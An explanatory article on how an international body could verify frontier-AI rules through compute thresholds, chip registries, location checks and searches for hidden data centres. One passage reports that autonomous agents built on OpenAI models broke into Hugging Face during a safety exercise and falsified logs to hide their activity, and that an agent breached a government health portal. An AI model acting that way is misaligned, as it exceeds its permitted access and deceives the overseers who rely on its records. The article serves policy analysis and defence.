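# How an international supervisory body could verify frontier-AI rules: monitoring compute, model weights and training runs across borders

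## What an international AI supervisor would have to check

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and scientists have proposed an international organisation that would set standards for these models and check that states and companies follow the standards. No such body exists, and the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, have not signed the most prominent proposal for one. Checking compliance would be harder than writing the standards. The body would have to establish facts about work done inside guarded buildings, on chips that look the same from outside whatever they are computing, without taking the secrets of the people it inspects.

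### The proposal

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories have not committed to creating this institution.

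Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the statement at its launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France and Japan did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* also notes. The statement stayed open to other leaders. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from the interested states are now to discuss possible international mechanisms.

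Two other proposals appeared within weeks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as an example for verification. Then on 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for a narrower body. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), this body would set containment standards for models with strong hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The scientists argued that voluntary promises by industry are not enough.

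An international supervisor would have to check AI models before release, because they can cause harm while still in testing. VOA, relaying Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Biometric Update points out that these systems were still in testing and had not reached customers.

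### What exists instead

Several countries, including Britain and Japan, run public institutes that test AI models, and these have begun to work together. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed to explore sharing testing practice between the British AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The institutes have expertise but no power to inspect anything abroad.

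In the United States the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will therefore choose and pay its own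 auditor, and no foreign government is involved.

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Before the November round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The statements made public after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November were less specific. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not describe their content or timing, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should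 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

The incident channel still lacks the rules it needs to work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on.

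France has gathered a smaller coalition of six countries and ten AI companies, which backed a "Paris call" on 9 November. Under it, the companies accept some independent testing and promise to give early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Those two meetings are the next opportunities for governments to move from "explore" to a mandate to negotiate.

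### How developers make a frontier model

What a supervisory body can measure depends on how developers make these models, and the process leaves some large physical traces.

A supervisor's checks would begin with chips. Compute is the computing work that chips do, or their capacity to do it, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Because data centres contain many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply power and cooling and connect the chips with very fast cables. The connections must be fast because a single job is spread over all the chips, which constantly exchange partial results.

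A training run is the computing job that produces a model. The model starts as an enormous list of random numbers, called weights. The chips process a batch of text, and the model predicts each next fragment of it. The training program measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and the last copy is the run's finished product.

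A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number chosen for illustration, would take about 12 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents running at their combined rated speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Real runs never reach the rated speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take 29 days. With 1,000 chips at the same efficiency, it would take eight years. Big training runs therefore need big sites, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and most plans for monitoring AI start from that fact.

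Post-training is further training, done after the first large run, that teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long tasks or refuse dangerous requests. It can change the model's abilities considerably, so a supervisor may learn little about the later weights from a safety test on the earlier ones. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers, uses the same chips as training, so a supervisor cannot tell from a chip count alone which of the two a data centre is doing.

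A model's weights are stored as a file. A trillion weights at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. This is awkward for the supervisor, because training is expensive and visible but the file it produces is easy to copy.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A developer could therefore give the supervisory body the hash of a model's weights while keeping the weights secret. Inspectors who later examined the weights under agreed conditions could recompute the hash to check that the file was the same. The hash would not show whether the developer had chosen the right file in the first place.

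### Why rivals want verification before limits

The most detailed study of the subject is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by Mauricio Baker of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and several co-authors. It explains why a state may be reluctant to limit its AI development alone. The state may fall behind a rival that carries on, and for some dangers its restraint would not make it safer. If an AI system that escapes human control would do damage everywhere, a careful country gains little from its own care while another is careless. Each government can therefore sincerely want both sides to hold back and still refuse to go first.

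The argument already shapes domestic politics. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that lobbyists in the US Congress reversed a push for regulation by warning that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and they say Beijing retreated from its own stricter proposals at about the same time. Bessent made the same point in the interview in which he praised the military understanding, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with that understanding.

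Inspectors are also distrusted, because a person with enough access to confirm what a company trained might have enough access to steal it. Model weights, training data and code are among the most valuable secrets a technology company holds. Baker and colleagues therefore count a method as useful only if it protects confidential material and also works against a state that is determined to cheat. These requirements are in tension, and much of the technical research is aimed at meeting both.

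Good verification would not by itself produce a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the modest September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Baker and colleagues respond that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fast cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. A serious AI disaster, or a near miss, could do the same. Governments would then have to work with whatever verification methods were ready. These take years to develop, which is a reason to begin before the politics looks promising.

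### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and considered only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide verification into four tasks, distinguishing declared use, meaning computing work reported to the supervisory body, from undeclared use.

| Task | What the supervisory body has to establish | A violation it should catch |
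|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work happened as described: this code and these data produced these weights | A developer reports one training run and carries out another |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule demands | A developer releases a model that failed a required safety test |
| 2A | Known data centres did the declared work and nothing else of any size | A registered site trains a second, unreported model |
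| 2B | Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips | A state builds a site and never registers it |

All four tasks have to succeed. Perfect answers on 1A and 1B would show only that the reported models are in order, and a state that wanted to break the rules would probably do it with an unreported model. The tasks also depend on one another. To decide whether a site had capacity to spare (2A), inspectors need to know how much compute the declared work took (1A). The run described earlier occupied 100,000 chips for 29 days at 40 per cent efficiency. If the operator claimed only 20 per cent, the run would appear to need 58 days, leaving 29 days free for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating how efficient a given job could have been as an open research problem.

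Model weights do not fit neatly into any one of the four. Copying a file uses almost no compute, so power meters and chip counts will not detect it. 2A or 2B would cover the copy only when someone runs it on a great many chips, and anyone using stolen weights on fewer chips falls outside the scheme altogether.

Today's arrangements cover only a small part of these tasks. The testing institutes, the auditors under the White House accord and the evaluators in the Paris call all do type 1B work, mostly on models that developers choose to show them. None of these arrangements lets one country confirm a training run in another or rule out the existence of an undeclared data centre.

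Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually fill in the rest, using six largely independent sources of evidence. The first is security features built into AI chips. The second and third are devices attached around the chips, one to intercept the data passing between them and the other to record physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These human sources could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and well-drilled workforce. The technical sources should give firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress on problems listed in the study. Baker and colleagues also warn that such thorough monitoring could leak secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it, which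 is one reason to leave small-scale computing unmonitored.

Even flawless monitoring would show only whether a developer had followed the rule. Inspectors might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of FLOP, or that the model scored below a given mark on a test of dangerous knowledge, but they would not have shown whether the model was safe. Baker and colleagues leave that question to the people who write the rules.

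## Writing a rule that can be measured

Most governments could sign up to the goal of "no dangerous model without safety checks", but inspectors could not enforce it as written because it contains nothing they can count, time or examine. Drafters have to replace it with a narrower claim about chips, computing jobs or test results, and every such claim covers only part of the goal.

### Claims that an inspector can test

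The most common replacement is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. A developer might claim that a training run used fewer than 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors would work out the total from the number of chips, the length of the run and the efficiency. The threshold covers the slow and expensive part of making a model, but not what the model can do afterwards. Its effect also depends on which compute the drafters count. If they count only the first large run, a developer can move work into post-training. If they leave out compute used by others, a developer who starts from another company's finished weights begins with a count near zero.

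Under a limit on chips, nobody may keep more than a set number of chips, or more than a set combined speed, outside a monitored site. Counting hardware is simpler than reconstructing a finished training run, and the limit applies before anyone has trained anything. But a small cluster running for a year can do as much work as one four times its size running for three months, so a chip limit would delay a patient developer but not stop them.

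"Inference only" means that a data centre may run existing models but may not train new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, begins its chip monitoring with this distinction, because it would let people keep using the AI they already have. Training and inference are hard to separate, though. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is inference. Even a site that does only inference could be running thousands of AI agents that are designing the next model.

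The claim that the model with a given hash passed a given set of tests is closest to the original goal. But the tests can only be run once the weights exist and can be copied. The result also applies only to that one file, so the developer would need to repeat the tests after any further post-training. The claim is useful only if the tests are good, which inspectors would have to establish separately.

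### The thresholds in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them, including the study by Baker and colleagues, focus on methods and do not set numerical thresholds. The four that do are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and three 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

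| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
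| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because the drafters have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that a limit set too high could be disastrous, so they set theirs low, at 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another of that size. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25, so developers could keep building models of today's size with permission.

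Scher and colleagues also favor a lower limit because they expect algorithms and training data to improve before any agreement takes effect. A model at their limit would then be more capable, perhaps much more, than a model of the same size today. They accept that a low limit has drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI abilities and costs to industry.

### From FLOP to chips, days and megawatts

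A FLOP total is of little use to an inspector until it is converted into the size of a facility. The number of chips a run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can complete in the time available. If an H100 achieves 35 per cent of its rated 990 trillion FLOP per second, a little less than in the earlier example, it completes about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 37,000 chips to finish in that time.

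Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The table applies both figures to runs of different sizes.

| Training run | H100s needed in 90 days | Power | Price of the chips | H100s needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
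| 10^27 FLOP | 370,000 | 370 MW | $12 billion | 92,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 37 MW | $1.2 billion | 9,200 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 3.7 MW | $120 million | 920 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 370 | 0.4 MW | $12 million | 92 |

A developer can use a smaller site by training for longer. Spreading the 10^26 run over a year instead of three months cuts the chips needed to a quarter and the power from 37 megawatts to about 9. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, so this site would fall just below that threshold. The nine-month delay would hurt a company racing to release a product, but might matter much less to a government that only wants the capability in secret.

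The 35 per cent efficiency figure is a guess. At 20 per cent, the 90-day run would need 65,000 chips, and at 50 per cent only 26,000. Converting a FLOP limit into a chip limit therefore requires an assumption about how efficiently engineers will learn to use the chips.

The same arithmetic explains the proposed limit of 16 H100s. A cluster of that size can perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. After three weeks it would pass 10^22 FLOP, above which Scher and colleagues require approval, and no inspector would be monitoring it. It would need almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned. The limit therefore allows some small unapproved runs to go unnoticed, but makes banned runs impractical for anyone with a single unmonitored cluster.

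*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the same FLOP limits as Aguirre's proposal, but its limit on cluster speed is ten times lower. At 35 per cent efficiency, the largest cluster that Aguirre allows would need about 11 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while the largest one in *A Narrow Path* would need nine years. Under *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would therefore be almost the only constraint on a developer using a single site, who would hardly ever come near the FLOP limit.

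### The thresholds already in law

Governments have so far used compute thresholds to decide who has to report, not to ban anything. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to DLA Piper (2026), California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, with Illinois's audit requirements following a year later. Developers covered by the Illinois law must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate there.

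Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the laws impose heavier duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois text counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching number formats.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25, ten times lower than the American ones, and so covers more models, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. The same model could therefore be above the European threshold and below the American ones. An international body would have to choose one of these numbers or set its own.

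### How well compute tracks danger

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took far less compute. Most of the year's models from a leading developer therefore fall below the threshold in all three state laws. Legislators could not have known this, because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret and outsiders had been guessing too high.

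California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 line for the gap.

Several things are weakening the link between compute and danger. The most important is that algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls to a third each year, reaching that ability will take about 10^25 FLOP after two years, or some 4,100 H100s running for 90 days, and about 460 H100s after four years. If it falls to a sixth each year, the same 90-day run will need about 1,000 chips after two years and about 29 after four. A fixed threshold would go out of date within a few years at the slower rate, and at the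 faster rate it would have little value by the time states had ratified the treaty.

Post-training weakens the link further. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many test results into a single score, and finds that the best scores began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to heavy reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports figures from Anthropic's own version of the index. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first large training run, but after post-training they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. A threshold that covered only the first run would have treated the three models as nearly the same.

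Drafters can reduce this problem by counting post-training compute or by giving it a separate limit, as Scher and colleagues do. Just 37 H100s could reach their limit of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters that small.

A limit on each training run also fails to cover research. A developer could carry out thousands of experiments, each far below the threshold, and find a better algorithm that makes the model from the next permitted run much more powerful. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of this work, even if training runs grow little.

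### Why regulators keep using compute

Even so, no other measure is available as early as compute. A developer has to choose the size of a run and assemble the chips before training starts, so a supervisory body can ask questions before the model exists. Few organisations can spend a billion dollars on chips for one job. Scher and colleagues regard verification as practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them. An inspector can also check a compute claim against power use and chip counts without learning much about how the model works.

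Even McCandlish wants to change the threshold rather than abolish it. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Any compute threshold favours the most efficient developers, because they can train equally capable models with less compute.

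Lowering the compute threshold brings in more developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a 10^25 threshold in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates also criticized the draft, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

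An international body would find it harder to choose a threshold. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP draws under 4 megawatts, so a threshold at that level would cover more of the dangerous models but also more sites that satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of the system. Better algorithms force the threshold down towards that point, and faster chips let a developer do the same work in a smaller building.

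Compute is therefore more useful for deciding whom to inspect than for deciding what is dangerous. A training run above the threshold would trigger an inspection and a set of tests, and the test results would determine whether the developer could go ahead. Small errors in the threshold, in either direction, would be tolerable under this rule but not if crossing the threshold triggered a ban.

### Other triggers

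The simplest fix is a threshold that officials can change. Scher and colleagues would allow theirs to change after the agreement takes effect, with consent required from only a few states, starting with the United States and China. This would make revisions faster but give other states less say. Each revision would also reopen the argument over who gains from it, since a lower threshold hurts whoever is about to start a large training run.

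Capability triggers base the duties on what a model can do. *A Narrow Path* contains one: a developer needs a licence to make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute is used. The hard part is finding a measurement that rivals would accept. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after its first large training run. Laboratories would agree on common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

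Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but not a limit based on it. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Faisal reports that Kaplan also worries a cap might push developers towards small first runs followed by heavier and possibly less safe post-training.

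Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that loss depends on each company's data and on how it splits text into fragments. An inspector therefore could not simply compare figures from different companies. Loss is still a useful signal. Mowshowitz sees little change in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a large improvement from there to GPT-6.2.

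Kaplan would combine several measures taken after post-training: a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check them. These measures track the danger much more closely than a FLOP count does, but they are also much harder to define in a treaty. The evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that such abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A state that disliked a result could easily dispute it.

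Rules can also apply to the company instead of the model. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws is a crude example. It is easy to check and exempts small firms, but it is nearly useless in an agreement between countries because government laboratories have no revenue.

A more ambitious rule would cover everything a company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job by chip type, hours and purpose, and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent when the company agrees to slow down, and 51 per cent then goes to serving customers. Such a rule covers the small experiments that a limit on single runs misses. But it depends on honest labels, since the same chips can run safety or capabilities experiments. Dean and Larsen concede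 that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

California may try something similar before any international body does. A state report published on 16 November 2026 recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends letting the state cap that amount, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. These are recommendations, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

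Inspectors would need far more access to check rules of this kind than to count chips. METR has already tried to judge from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A foreign government would have had to trust the conclusions without seeing that evidence.

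## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

To count the world's AI chips, inspectors would have to track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also have to find the chips that people bought before the agreement and never declared, which would be much harder.

### From the factory to the data centre

Several firms help make each AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia draws the circuits. A factory then uses lithography machines to print them on silicon with light. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

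Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few firms can do any of the steps in making the best chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A supervisory body with staff at a handful of plants could therefore record most of the world's new AI chips.

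The supervisory body could also check one firm's figures against another's. Each chip model has a fixed amount of memory, so if memory makers had shipped enough for 10 million chips but packaging plants had reported only 9 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other million. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a cruder check based on a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines, which limit its output. Inspectors could also examine sample chips midway through production for the security features that an agreement requires.

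These records would go into a chip registry listing every chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would update it after each sale or move. Inspectors visiting a data centre would compare the serial numbers in the racks with the registry. If a chip listed at that site was missing, or one not listed there was present, it would mean that the chip had been moved without a report.

Koopmanschap and Barten would add two rules. States would normally refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines out of the monitored system, and they would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think this would be enough today, because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret, and states could shut the known ones as a last resort. But they assess only technical feasibility, not whether Taiwan, for example, would close a factory at an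 inspector's request.

A registry of only new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute, because the total is growing quickly. It rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that growth continued, chips sold after the registry opened would make up about 62 per cent of all compute after one year and 85 per cent after two. The older chips would keep working, though, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them each year.

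### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where chips should be, which may not be where they are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips there in 2024. If all of them had been H100s in one place, they could have done a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

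In November 2025 US prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they accused three more people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At about $31,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s, nearly enough to complete one 10^26 run in 90 days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, also helped to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules. Nvidia says the diversion found so far is negligible compared with the capacity China already has.

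Location verification would let a chip's maker check remotely where the chip is. A server sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. Someone could delay the reply, but this would only make the chip look further away. The method cannot identify the building, and a chip that does not reply might be in China or switched off, so somebody would still have to visit.

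Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly for customers who want to monitor their own chips. It works first on Blackwell chips, because the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, have weaker security features, according to TechRound. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool and would check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if each chip had the computing power of three H100s, 100,000 of them would provide only about 1.5 per cent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

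US law may soon require more. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users. The bill accepts three kinds of evidence: site inspections, sworn statements and location signals. Location signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found in September that they were also the cheapest.

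In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

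On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

Even if it became law, the act would provide only part of an international registry, because chipmakers would report to the US government and other states would have to rely on what it chose to share. The act would make it possible to locate chips but not to switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to run.

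### Chips made in China

Most of this tracking relies on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so it works less well for chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented foreign computers. That year Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, measured by the chips' rated speed. Nvidia has since stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to ship there. Foreign sales records therefore cover a shrinking share of the compute China adds.

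Outsiders can still estimate China's chip output. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue, so it knows a good deal about the machines in Chinese factories. The number of machines limits output, but actual output also depends on how many of the printed chips work, and only the factory knows that. Another bill in the US defence package, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of such equipment. That could slow Chinese production, but foreigners would also know less about it.

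An accurate count would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese factories. Beijing would presumably demand the same access to plants that supply American companies, and it would have little reason to join a registry whose main purpose was to keep chips out of China. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules at home and leave open how the United States and China would check each other. Epoch estimates that each of the biggest American cloud companies owns more AI compute than all Chinese companies together. But the 1.12 million H100-equivalents it attributes to Chinese owners could, in theory, complete 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

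### How many chips nobody can place

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of that search. They start from Epoch's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and a mix of small known companies and unknown owners holds 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

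The figures are labelled "chips" but almost certainly count H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure of 1.12 million also fits, since it is 5.5 per cent of 20.2 million, which matches China's share of computing power. The unit matters because inspectors count physical chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be about 430,000 TPUv7s.

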